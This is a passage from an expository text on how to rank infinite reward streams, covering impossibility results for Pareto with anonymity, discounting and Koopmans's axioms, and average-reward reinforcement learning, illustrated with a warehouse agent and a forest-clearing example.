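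2. Reordering the second stream doesn't change which of these two values applies. By the same law, either almost all second streams give probability 0 or almost all give probability 1. The overall probability that the first stream is better is therefore also 0 or 1.
3. The coins are alike, so the second stream is better with the same probability. The streams can't both be better than each other, so both probabilities are 0, and almost all pairs tie.
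4. It follows that some stream u* ties with almost every stream. Take a random stream and reverse its first reward. The result is just as random, so it almost certainly ties with u* too. But then the original and the altered stream tie with each other, although they differ only on day 1. Pareto forbids this.

If rewards can take any value from 0 to 1, weak Pareto is enough for the last step. Consider the streams whose reward is at most 3/4 on day 1, at most 7/8 on day 2, at most 15/16 on day 3, and so on. A stream of random rewards meets all these limits with probability about 0.58. If we raise the rewards in each of these streams by 1/8 on day 1, 1/16 on day 2, and so on, every day improves and all rewards stay below 1. Almost all the original streams tie with u*, so their improved versions are better than u*. The two groups therefore can't overlap, but each has probability about 0.58, so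 their total probability would be more than 1, which is impossible.

Familiar rules avoid the contradiction by violating Pareto or being incomplete. Two coin-toss streams almost certainly have the same average reward of 1/2, so ranking by average reward ties them. The overtaking criterion almost certainly leaves them unranked, because the difference between their running totals crosses zero infinitely often.

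### From non-measurable to indescribable

In 1970 the logician Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The model satisfies the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice, but not the full axiom of choice. Zame encodes each pair of streams as a real number by interleaving their binary digits, so a non-measurable set of pairs would give a non-measurable set of numbers. The ranking therefore can't exist in Solovay's model, and no proof that uses only the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice can show that it exists. Zame compares this to geometry on a sphere, which shows that Euclid's parallel postulate doesn't follow from his other axioms.

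Solovay also constructed a universe in which the full axiom of choice holds and every set that a formula can define is measurable. Complete rankings that satisfy Pareto and anonymity exist in that universe, but no formula defines one. Zame concludes that nobody can write down a ranking and prove from the standard axioms, even with the axiom of choice, that it is complete and satisfies both Pareto and anonymity.

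A formula might still work under stronger assumptions. For example, Kurt Gödel's axiom of constructibility provides a definable order for going through all streams and settling every open pair. However, set theorists generally don't accept that axiom as true, and the resulting ranking would decide hard cases by a stream's place in the order, regardless of how good its rewards are.

### The error in Zame's first theorem

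Zame also claims falsely, in the abstract and first theorem, that any ranking that treats times alike must leave almost all pairs tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, disprove this with a small change to Svensson's construction. They group streams that are finite rearrangements of each other, then rank the groups, again using Szpilrajn's lemma but in a form that creates no new ties, so two streams tie only if they are in the same group. Each stream has only countably many finite rearrangements, so a random second stream has probability zero of being one of them. The ranking therefore strictly compares almost all pairs, and it satisfies Pareto and anonymity.

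Zame's mistake concerns the inner measure of a set, which is the highest probability of any measurable set inside it. Zame correctly shows that the pairs in which the first stream is better have inner measure zero, as do the pairs in which the second is better, but then infers that the two sets together have inner measure zero. This doesn't follow because inner measure, unlike probability, isn't subadditive. The inner measure of a combined set can be greater than the sum of the inner measures of its parts. For example, two non-measurable sets can together fill the whole space even though neither contains a measurable set of positive probability.

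In Greinecker and Nielsen's ranking, the two sets of strict preferences fill everything except a set of probability zero. The version for the journal that published Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, adds that each of these sets is as non-measurable as a set can be, with an inner measure of 0 and an outer measure of 1. (The outer measure is the lowest probability of any measurable set that contains the set.)

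Zame's other theorems stand, because their proofs assume that the ranking is measurable. Inner measure then equals probability, so the inference in step 3 is valid.

### Lauwers's proof with switching days

Frank Ramsey, who called discounting future enjoyments "ethically indefensible", also proved that if we color every pair of whole numbers red or blue, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs the same color. The theorem fails if we color infinite sets of numbers instead of pairs, because the axiom of choice provides a coloring in which every infinite set contains both a red infinite subset and a blue one. The red sets in such a coloring form a non-Ramsey set. Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that Solovay's first universe contains no non-Ramsey set, so proving that one exists takes more than dependent choice.

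Lauwers shows how to turn a complete ranking that satisfies Pareto and anonymity into a coloring of this kind. Suppose two depots take turns being open, and they switch on each day in some infinite set. The first depot opens on the first switching day, the second takes over on the next one, and so on. Each depot earns a reward of 1 on days it is open and 0 otherwise. We color the set of switching days red if the second depot's reward stream ranks higher than the first's, and blue if it ranks lower or the same.

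We can now change the color of any set by removing some of its days. The table shows what happens when the switching days are 1, 3, 6, 8, 10, ... and we remove day 1.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First depot, before | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ... |
| Second depot, before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ... |
| First depot, after | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ... |
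| Second depot, after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ... |

The depots exchange streams, except that the second depot doesn't get the opening two days.

- If the set was red, the better stream now belongs to the first depot, and the other stream has only lost open days. The smaller set is blue.
- If the set was blue because the first depot was better, that stream now belongs to the second depot but lacks its opening days. Removing a few later pairs of switching days lengthens the second depot's turns until it has at least as many extra open days as it lost. By anonymity the late days make up for the early ones, so the set is red.
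- If the set was blue because the depots tied, we keep the first switching day and remove the third and fourth, the seventh and eighth, and so on. The second depot gains infinitely many open days and the first loses them, so by Pareto the set is red.

The proof needs Pareto only for improvements on infinitely many days, whereas Zame's proof for streams of zeros and ones uses an improvement on a single day. Lauwers recalls Hermann Weyl's comparison of this sort of existence proof to learning that a treasure exists but not where it is. In this case we also know that nobody can write the ranking down explicitly.

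Dubey and Laguzzi consider an even weaker form of Pareto, which requires a strict preference only when all but finitely many days improve. They prove that whenever the reward levels rule out an anonymous numerical objective satisfying this axiom, every complete anonymous ranking that satisfies it yields a non-Ramsey set, so we can't explicitly describe such a ranking.

Dubey and Laguzzi's earlier paper, *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020), shows that complete rankings with Pareto and anonymity require strictly more of the axiom of choice than non-measurable or non-Ramsey sets do. Some mathematical universes contain both kinds of set but no such ranking. The paper also derives from such a ranking a set without the Baire property, a topological counterpart of measurability. Greinecker and Nielsen point out that this removes an assumption from the impossibility result. Solovay's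 construction relies on an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that the standard axioms can't prove it exists, but in 1984 Saharon Shelah constructed a universe without one in which all sets of real numbers have the Baire property.

### What a program can learn by reading a stream

Economists have mostly studied whether a ranking can be defined, rather than whether a program can compute it. The conclusions about programs below are inferences from the theorems above and standard facts about computation, except where a source is named.

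Suppose a program reads two streams one reward at a time. It can read only finitely many rewards before it gives a verdict. Say it compares (1, 0, 0, ...) with (0, 0, 0, ...) and correctly reports after k days that the first is better. It would have reported the same if the second stream had rewards of 1 on days k + 1 and k + 2. But then the second stream would be better, because anonymity lets us move one of its rewards to day 1, and Pareto then favors the stream with the extra reward. So no program can reliably confirm the strict preferences of a ranking that satisfies Pareto and anonymity, even if the ranking is incomplete.

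A program can estimate a discounted sum from the early rewards if there is a known limit on the size of every reward. With daily rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the rewards after the first thousand days add at most 0.0043 to a total that can be as high as 100. Without a limit, a huge reward on day 1,001 could outweigh all the earlier ones.

Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, study preferences over streams with no common limit on rewards. They assume these preferences are continuous in the product topology, where streams are close if they nearly agree over a long opening stretch. Under this assumption, if one stream is better than another, there is a date after which no improvement to the worse stream, however large, can reverse the preference.

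In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) connect this kind of continuity to what an agent can learn. In their framework, an objective assigns a number to every infinite history of states and actions. It is uniformly continuous if, for any desired accuracy, some finite number of opening steps is enough to determine any history's value to that accuracy. They prove that for every such objective, some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a finite number of samples. If a program can also compute the objective, a finite amount of computation is enough. The discounted sum meets both conditions. Average reward meets neither, because even the first million steps of an arbitrary history don't constrain its long-run average. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so failing them doesn't show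 that agents can't learn to maximize average reward.

### When programs generate the streams

A planning agent may have a program that generates the reward stream for each option, so it doesn't have to wait for the rewards. There are only countably many programs, so we can number all the streams they generate. We start with the Suppes–Sen grading principle and go through the pairs of streams in a fixed order. If a pair isn't ranked yet, we rank the lower-numbered stream above the other and add every comparison that follows by transitivity. The resulting ranking of these streams is complete, satisfies Pareto and anonymity, and has a written definition that doesn't use the axiom of choice.

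The ranking even has a numerical representation. We can give stream number s a weight of 1/2ˢ and score each stream by the total weight of the streams it is at least as good as. The Basu–Mitra theorem doesn't apply, because its proof needs uncountably many streams. But the objective depends on the numbering, so rewriting the programs in another programming language could change which plan the agent prefers.

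No program can calculate these scores, even approximately. Suppose a customer of the warehouse will order 100 parcels on the day a certain computer program finishes, and nothing on any other day. The reward stream contains a single 1 if the program finishes and only zeros if it doesn't. We can generate this stream by running the program one step per day. If the program ever finishes, the stream has the same score as (1, 0, 0, ...) by anonymity. Otherwise it has the score of (0, 0, 0, ...), which is lower by Pareto. We could therefore use an estimate with an error of less than half the gap between those two scores to determine whether the program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program (the undecidability of the halting problem).

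The argument applies to every numerical objective that satisfies Pareto and anonymity on these streams. It doesn't rule out estimating a discounted sum, because a late order has almost no discounted value, so missing it causes only a small error. Exact comparisons are still impossible in general, even with discounting. The customer's stream is better than (0, 0, 0, ...) exactly when the program finishes, so no program can always decide whether one program's stream dominates another's. This limit applies to any ranking that satisfies Pareto, complete or not.

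The closest published results seem to concern voting. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with finitely many voters, any rule for combining their preferences that meets a few basic conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, some rules meet those conditions without a dictator. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) constructs an infinite society that a program can fully describe, but in which any such rule would provide enough information to solve the halting problem.

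## First choice: give later rewards less weight

A numerical objective that responds to every improvement can't treat all times alike, so it has to count some times for more than others. Discounting favors the earlier ones. The discounted sum of a stream is

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + γ³u₄ + ...,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a parcel that ships tomorrow counts nine-tenths as much as one that ships today.

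If no reward exceeds M in size, the sum is at most M(1 + γ + γ² + ...) = M/(1 − γ), so it is finite. Ord lists avoiding infinite totals as a standard motive for discounting. In an orderly warehouse with γ = 0.9, careful packing is worth 20, alternating between rushing and tidying is worth about 15.8, and rushing once and never tidying is worth 12. If the shelves start out disorderly, tidying them and then packing carefully is worth 18, while packing without tidying is worth only 10, so the agent now has a reason to tidy.

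Without the limit on rewards, the discounted sum can still be infinite. For example, if rewards grow by 2 per cent a step and γ is 0.99, each term is 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098 times the one before.

Economists often multiply the sum by 1 − γ, which doesn't change the ranking. This normalised score is a weighted average of the rewards, so careful packing scores 2 whatever γ is.

### How far ahead the agent looks

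The weights 1, γ, γ², ... add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. With these weights, a reward of 1 every day forever is worth as much as 1/(1 − γ) days of the same reward without discounting.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight halves every | Steps that carry 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 steps | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 steps | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 steps | 4,603 |

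In each row, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the horizon, so the horizon is not a cut-off. The horizon is also measured in steps, so its length in time depends on how often the agent acts. With γ = 0.999, it is almost three years for an agent that acts once a day and less than 17 hours for one that acts every minute.

Raising γ can change the best plan more than once. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The value of that branch is 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at 12.5 when γ is one half and approaches zero as γ approaches 0 or 1. The agent therefore goes right for intermediate values of γ and left for very small or very large ones. An engineer who adjusts γ to make training easier may also change which plan the agent should prefer.

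### Why learning converges

A discounting agent can find the best plan without comparing whole streams. It keeps an estimate of each state's value and repeatedly applies the Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The update replaces the estimate for a state with the highest value, over all actions, of

reward + γ × expected estimate for the next state.

Here are the first rounds for the warehouse, with γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at zero:

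| Round | In order | In disarray | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 6.23 | 4.23 | 13.77 |
| Limit | 20 | 18 | 0 |

The largest error shrinks by at least a tenth each time. Rawat (2026) proves the general result in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most d in any state. An action earns the same reward under both, so its two scores differ by at most γd. The best action under one set therefore scores at most γd less under the other, so the two updated estimates also differ by at most γd.

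Mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction. It leaves exactly one set of values unchanged, and repeated updates approach those values from any starting point. Rawat also proves that always picking the best action according to these values does at least as well as any other policy, including those that use randomness or remember the past. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the contraction and the finite sum as the mathematical advantages of discounting.

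A more patient agent needs more rounds. By Rawat's count, cutting the error to a hundredth takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 90 at 0.95 and 459 at 0.99. Another method, policy iteration, alternates between computing the exact value of the current policy and improving the policy. It typically needs only five to ten rounds at any of these values of γ, though each round takes more computation. With γ = 1 the update no longer contracts, and the warehouse estimates rise by 2 every round without limit.

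These calculations assume that the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities. An agent that has to learn from experience can still converge, though more slowly, if it keeps a separate estimate for each state and action and explores enough. Rawat warns that convergence is not guaranteed in general once the agent replaces the table of estimates with an approximation such as a neural network.

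### What discounting keeps and what it gives up

The discounted sum meets every demand in the earlier table except anonymity. It satisfies Pareto because every weight is positive, and completeness because every stream of bounded rewards has a finite score. It is continuous because changing every reward by at most ε changes the normalised score by at most ε.

The failure can be large. With a daily γ of 0.999, a parcel that ships in forty years counts for less than one two-millionth as much as a parcel that ships today. The Basu–Mitra theorem shows that some failure of this kind is unavoidable, but proving that the weights must fall steadily with time requires further axioms.

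### Koopmans's route to impatience

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a preference for earlier satisfaction follows, at least for broad classes of consumption programs, from postulates that don't mention it. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists five. Two of them, continuity and stationarity, are familiar from the demands above. The other three are:

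- **Sensitivity:** changing consumption in the first period alone can change the value.
- **Non-complementarity:** the ranking of two options for the first period doesn't depend on what follows, and the ranking of two continuations doesn't depend on the first period.
- **Boundedness:** there is a best program and a worst one.

*How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* (Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra, 2020) gives a short proof that uses continuity, stationarity and Pareto. Suppose an ordinary day brings a reward of 2 and a bad day brings 0, the lowest possible reward. The proof shows that a bad day tomorrow must be better than a bad day today.

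1. Score each stream by the constant stream that ties with it, as in the proof of Diamond's theorem. By stationarity, the score of a stream that begins with 2 depends only on the score of the rest.
2. Consider t days of 2 followed by zeros forever. As t grows, the scores rise but can't exceed 2, so they approach some limit L. Putting another 2 in front produces the next stream in the sequence, so by continuity (2, L, L, L, ...) has a score of L. If L were less than 2, Pareto would put this stream above (L, L, L, ...), so L must be 2.
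3. A stream of twos with a single bad day is at least as good as one with zeros from that day on. Its score therefore also approaches 2 as the bad day moves further into the future.
4. Now suppose that (0, 2, 2, 2, ...) were at least as good as (2, 0, 2, 2, ...). By stationarity, we could put a 2 in front of both streams as often as we liked, so no further delay of the bad day would be an improvement either. A bad day today would then be at least as good as a bad day at any later date, and its score would have to be 2. But Pareto puts its score below 2.

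### Which axiom does the work

Stationarity is the main cause of impatience. If a ranking gives today a fixed share of the total weight and applies the same rule tomorrow, tomorrow gets the same share of what is left, and so less weight than today. In the discounted sum, today gets 1 − γ of the weight, tomorrow gets 1 − γ of the remaining γ, and so on.

The proof above doesn't isolate the effect of stationarity, because Pareto already rules out anonymity for any numerical objective. Asheim and colleagues therefore weaken Pareto and assume only minimal continuity. Their weaker Pareto condition requires only that improvements never make a stream worse, and that lowering the first reward of a constant stream does make it worse. An anonymous numerical objective, such as the lowest reward in the stream, can meet these conditions, but no such objective is also stationary.

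Stationarity implies discounting only in combination with the other axioms. Average reward is stationary and anonymous, but changing the first day's reward does not affect it. The overtaking criterion is stationary, anonymous and responsive to every improvement, but no numerical function represents it.

Even the overtaking criterion is slightly impatient, because it ranks x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Asheim and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Dutta that every ranking with Pareto and stationarity must also put x above y if it compares the two. Suppose instead that y were at least as good as x. By stationarity, putting a 1 in front of both would preserve their ranking, so x would be at least as good as (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). That stream is better than y by Pareto, so x would be better than y, which contradicts the assumption.

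Impatience alone doesn't give the discounted sum. To get it, Koopmans strengthened the part of non-complementarity that concerns the present, so that it covers the first two periods. If two streams differ only in those periods, their ranking must not depend on the shared continuation. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden, 2009) describes this as the most ethically questionable axiom. It forbids preferring (1, 4, 5, 5, 5, ...) to (2, 2, 5, 5, 5, ...) while also preferring (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, ...) to (1, 4, 2, 2, 2, ...). But one might hold both preferences, because replacing 2, 2 with 1, 4 takes from the worst-off generation to help the second worst-off in the first case and the best-off in the second.

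*Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) corrects a technical flaw in Koopmans's result, whose axioms unintentionally forced utility to be bounded. It replaces continuity over whole streams with simpler conditions, including tail robustness, which requires that if a stream is better than some constant stream, it stays better when that constant replaces every reward after a sufficiently late date, and likewise if it is worse. Together with stationarity and the axiom about the first two periods, these conditions hold exactly when streams are ranked by a discounted sum of some function of the rewards. The preferences then determine γ uniquely.

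### The forest that discounting clears

Lauwers gives an example where a discounted sum favors a plan that most people would find hard to defend. A society that depends on a forest can harvest it sustainably, which gives every generation a utility of 0.20 forever. Or it can leave the forest alone for n generations and then cut at full capacity for the next n, each of which gets a utility of 1. The trees are then extinct, and every later generation gets 0. A longer wait lets the forest grow enough to support a longer period of clearing.

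Sustainable use has a normalised score of 0.20 for any γ. For clearing, the n ones start after n generations, so the score is

(1 − γ)(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + ... + γ²ⁿ⁻¹) = γⁿ − γ²ⁿ.

If we write x for γⁿ, this is x − x², which has its maximum of 0.25 at x = 1/2. The best time to start clearing is therefore when the weight on a generation has fallen to about half. With γ = 0.99 that takes 69 generations, and clearing is then better than the alternative, at 0.25 compared with 0.20.

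| γ | Best n | Score of clearing | Values of n that beat 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 | None |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.25 | 4 to 12 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.25 | 33 to 127 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.25 | 324 to 1,285 |

Clearing beats sustainable use whenever γⁿ lies between about 0.276 and 0.724. If γ itself is in that range, n = 1 is enough. If γ is higher, its powers decrease in steps too small to skip the range, so some n works. Making the society more patient therefore only postpones the clearing. Clearing reaches exactly 0.25 only when some power of γ equals one half, although Lauwers states that it can do so for every γ. When γ is below about 0.276, no clearing plan reaches 0.20. If the society must choose among these plans, it therefore keeps the forest only when it is too impatient to wait for the trees to grow.

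The result depends on having no limit on n. For any single clearing plan, γⁿ − γ²ⁿ approaches zero as γ approaches 1, so a patient enough society prefers sustainable use to that plan. If the forest could never support more than 100 generations of clearing, any γ above about 0.997 would be enough to make sustainable use the preferred choice. Without a limit, for each γ there is a longer clearing plan that scores higher than sustainable use. Yet sustainable use eventually produces more in total than any clearing plan, since its running total passes n after 5n generations.

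### Dictatorship of the present

Once γ is fixed, changes to rewards far enough in the future can't reverse a strict preference. Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, calls this property a dictatorship of the present. A welfare function has it if, whenever it ranks one stream strictly above another, there is a date after which no change to either stream would reverse the ranking.

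In the forest example with γ = 0.99, that date comes after generation 276. Suppose we raise the utility of every later generation under sustainable use from 0.20 to the maximum of 1. Sustainable use then scores 0.20 + 0.8 × γ²⁷⁶, which is just under 0.25, so clearing still wins. The society would choose clearing even if it gave everyone after generation 276 the worst possible life and sustainable use gave them the best.

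For any two streams with rewards between 0 and 1, changes after date T can alter the difference between their normalised scores by at most 2γᵀ. If the scores differ, this bound eventually falls below the gap between them, and later changes can't reverse the ranking. The date when this happens depends on the pair, and with γ = 0.99 it comes about 69 generations later each time the gap halves. The discounted sum therefore gives every generation some weight, as Pareto requires, but the far future affects the ranking only when two plans are almost tied on everything earlier. This argument requires a limit on rewards.

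A different formula may not help. Asheim and colleagues (2020) prove that every numerical objective with continuity, Pareto and stationarity is a dictatorship of the present when it compares streams that settle towards a limit. The idea is in step 2 of the proof of impatience. Enough days of 2 followed by the worst possible future score nearly 2, and by the same reasoning, enough days of 1 followed by the best possible future score barely more than 1. Whether the result extends to streams that never settle is an open question.

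### Discounting as a chance of survival

The same formula can come from an agent that gives all rewards equal weight but may not survive to collect them. Suppose the warehouse closes each night with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. It opens on day t only if it survives t − 1 nights, which has probability γᵗ⁻¹. The expected total reward without discounting is therefore

1 × u₁ + γ × u₂ + γ² × u₃ + ...,

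which is the discounted sum. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is now the expected number of days that the warehouse stays open.

On this reading, γ is an estimate that can be wrong. Choosing 0.99 means predicting that the warehouse will last 100 days on average, and the owner can compare that with how long similar businesses last. In the forest example, if each generation has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, clearing the forest gives a higher expected total utility than sustainable use, 25 compared with 20. If the risk is much lower, it doesn't justify using 0.99, and any discounting beyond what the risk justifies is a pure time preference that needs a moral defense.

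A single γ is also wrong if the agent's actions affect survival. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this by multiplying γ by a survival probability that depends on the state and action. Adding the same positive amount to every reward raises the value of every plan equally when γ is fixed, but with the survival probability included, it favors plans that keep the warehouse open longer.

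### When nobody knows the risk

An uncertain risk can make the expected total infinite again, as we saw for a constant nightly risk h that is uniformly distributed from zero upwards. For example, if h is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of reaching day t is the average of (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹ over all values of h. This is exactly 1/t, the same as in the earlier example of a known risk that declines over time.

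Each night the warehouse survives is evidence that its risk is low. If it reaches day t, the chance that it closes that night is 1/(t + 1). Ord notes that the effective discount rate falls towards the lowest risk the agent considers possible, which here is zero.

The problem remains even if high risks are ruled out. Suppose h is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.002, so its average is one in a thousand. The warehouse has about one chance in 20 of reaching day 10,000, compared with one in 22,000 if h is known to be exactly that average, because the warehouse almost always survives that long when h is very low.

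Whether the total is infinite depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) uses an exponential distribution for the risk, so the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average risk, and the sum of these probabilities is also infinite. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses the gamma distributions, a broader family that includes the exponential. There, the expected lifetime is finite exactly when the shape parameter is greater than 1, so that the probability density falls to zero as the risk approaches zero. Both papers arrive at hyperbolic discounting, under which an agent's preferences can reverse as time passes.

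If an agent starts with the uniform distribution over h, its expected remaining lifetime is still infinite no matter how many nights its own warehouse stays open. But if another warehouse with the same unknown risk closed on its mth night, the agent's estimate of its own expected lifetime would drop from infinity to m + 1 days. Nobody can collect such evidence about something that can end only once, such as humanity.

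## Second choice: rank by the long-run average

A policy's average reward, also called its gain, is the limit of its mean reward per step:

lim (u₁ + u₂ + ... + uₙ)/n, as n grows.

The long-run average gives every day the same weight, so swapping the rewards of two days never changes the result. In the warehouse, careful packing averages 2, alternating between rushing and tidying averages 1.5, and rushing once and never tidying averages 1. From disorderly shelves, tidying and then packing carefully also averages 2, while packing anyway averages 1, so the agent has a reason to tidy without any discount factor. The average also ranks sustainable use of Lauwers's forest, which scores 0.20, above every clearing plan, which scores 0 because only finitely many generations gain from it.

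### Time spent in each state

We can compute the average from how often the agent is in each state. Suppose careful packing leaves the shelves in disarray one time in ten, and the agent tidies whenever that happens. Let d be the long-run share of mornings with orderly shelves. The shelves are orderly the next morning after nine-tenths of orderly mornings and after all disorderly ones, so d = 0.9d + (1 − d), which gives d = 10/11. The agent earns 2 on orderly days and 0 on the others, so its average is 20/11 per day.

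The shares 10/11 and 1/11 are the policy's stationary distribution. If today's state has these probabilities, so does tomorrow's.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) explains that every stationary policy has an average reward when there are finitely many states and actions. But that average can depend on where the agent starts. In the original warehouse, without accidents, the state never changes if the agent packs with care when the shelves are in order and packs anyway when they aren't. So its average reward is 2 if the shelves start in order and 1 if they start in disarray.

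Researchers usually avoid this problem with one of two assumptions, both described in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rojas and Lee, 2025). Under the unichain assumption, each policy eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting, whatever the start, so it has only one average. Under the communicating assumption, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. A particular policy may still get stuck, but the best achievable average is the same from every start. The warehouse is communicating, because rushing leads to disarray and tidying leads back, and its best average is 2 from both states.

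### When the running average never settles

A policy that depends on the date can produce a stream with no long-run average. For example, the running average of the earlier stream of ever-longer runs of zeros and ones keeps swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91. An objective can still score such a stream by the lower or upper limit of those swings, but the choice affects the ranking. This stream ranks below a constant stream of 0.1 if scored by the lower limit, and above a constant stream of 0.9 if scored by the upper limit.

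The choice of limit also affects how the agent treats chance. Suppose it can toss a fair coin to choose between this stream and its mirror image, which swaps the ones and zeros. The expected reward is then 0.5 every day, so the coin toss scores 0.5 by either limit. Each stream on its own scores 0.09 by the lower limit and 0.91 by the upper limit. The agent therefore prefers to toss the coin if it uses the lower limit, and to pick either stream outright if it uses the upper.

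Discounting and then letting γ approach 1 doesn't help, because the normalised discounted score for the stream above keeps swinging too. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, shows that this score ends up between the lower and upper limits of the running average, so it converges to the long-run average if that average exists.

### The argument from limited agents

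*A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) recommends average reward for tasks where the best policy keeps returning to the same states. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) go further in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, arguing that discounting gives no well-defined objective for an endless task if the agent can't represent every possible policy.

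The argument starts from the usual definition, which calls a policy optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. This is only a partial order, because one policy can be better in some states and worse in others. That doesn't matter if the agent can store a separate choice for every state, since some policy is then best in all states at once. But most interesting problems have too many states for that, so the agent uses function approximation, such as a neural network, which can represent only some policies. If the best policy isn't among them, there may be no representable policy that does at least as well as the others in every state. In that case, "best representable policy" has no meaning under this definition.

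Suppose, for example, that the warehouse agent can't see the shelves and must give the same instruction every morning. "Pack" means packing with care if the shelves are in order and packing anyway if they aren't. "Switch" means rushing if they are in order and tidying if they aren't. Careful packing causes disarray one time in a hundred, and γ is 0.9.

| Policy | Discounted value from order | Discounted value from disarray | Average reward |
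|---|---|---|---|
| Always pack | 19.2 | 10 | 1 |
| Always switch | 15.8 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
| Pack in order, switch in disarray (unavailable) | 19.8 | 17.8 | 1.98 |

The last policy is best from both states, but the agent can't follow it. Of the other two, packing is better from order and switching is better from disarray, so the usual definition doesn't rank them, but average reward does. Always packing has an average reward of only 1, because the shelves eventually fall into disarray and stay there.

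### What a fixed start would change

We can assign a probability to the warehouse opening in each state, weight the discounted values by those probabilities, and give every policy a single number. Always packing wins if the chance of opening in order is above about 55 per cent, and always switching wins if it is lower. This gives a complete ranking of any set of policies, whatever the agent can represent.

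Naik and colleagues reject this objective. They say it gives too much importance to the early part of the agent's life, since the agent may never see its starting states again and may spend its time in quite different ones. This could matter in the table's example, where an agent that starts in order would choose to pack and end up earning 1 a day forever instead of 1.5.

But this is an objection to impatience, and it leaves the weighted objective well defined. The claim in the paper's title holds for the definition that compares policies in every state, but not for discounting from a fixed start, which is an optimisation problem whose answer Naik and colleagues consider wrong for endless tasks. Someone who cares more about early rewards has no reason to accept that judgement.

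Average reward can also have the problem that Naik and colleagues find in discounting. If careful packing never causes disarray, always packing averages 2 when it starts in order and 1 when it starts in disarray, while always switching averages 1.5 from either start, so neither policy is better from every start. Naik and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that the starting state doesn't affect a policy's long-run behavior.

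Without that assumption, there may be no best policy even from a fixed start. Suppose the agent still can't see the shelves, careful packing is still safe, and a new instruction, "tidy", restores order in a disorderly warehouse but wastes the day in an orderly one. The agent starts in disarray and each morning tidies with probability ε and otherwise packs. For any ε above zero, it eventually restores order and then averages 2(1 − ε), so lowering ε raises the average. But at ε = 0 the agent never tidies, and the average drops to 1. The discounted value from disarray has no such jump, and with γ = 0.9 it is highest when ε is about 0.14.

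### How γ cancels out

Naik and colleagues prefer to weight each state by the share of time that the policy itself spends there. If d(s) is that share and v(s) is the discounted value from state s, then for every γ below 1,

(1 − γ) × Σ d(s)v(s) = average reward.

To see why, suppose we draw today's state from the policy's stationary distribution. The state on every later day then has the same distribution, so the expected reward each day is the policy's average, and the expected discounted sum is that average divided by 1 − γ. For example, under the policy of always switching, each state occurs on half the mornings. The mean of the policy's two discounted values is 15, and multiplying by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives its average, 1.5. Any other weights on time with a finite sum would likewise multiply every policy's average by the same constant.

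Whether a discounting algorithm maximises average reward can depend on γ. Naik and colleagues show this with a process that has a single choice, between left and right. Going left brings +1 at once, and going right brings +2 later. Suppose both routes return to the choice after five steps, and the +2 arrives on the fifth. Left then produces (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, ...), with an average of 0.2, and right produces (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, ...), with an average of 0.4.

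At the choice, left is worth 1/(1 − γ⁵) and right is worth 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵). Right is better when 2γ⁴ > 1, which means when γ is above about 0.84. (If the +2 came one step later, the threshold would be about 0.87.) An agent with γ below 0.84 goes left every time and earns half the average reward it could.

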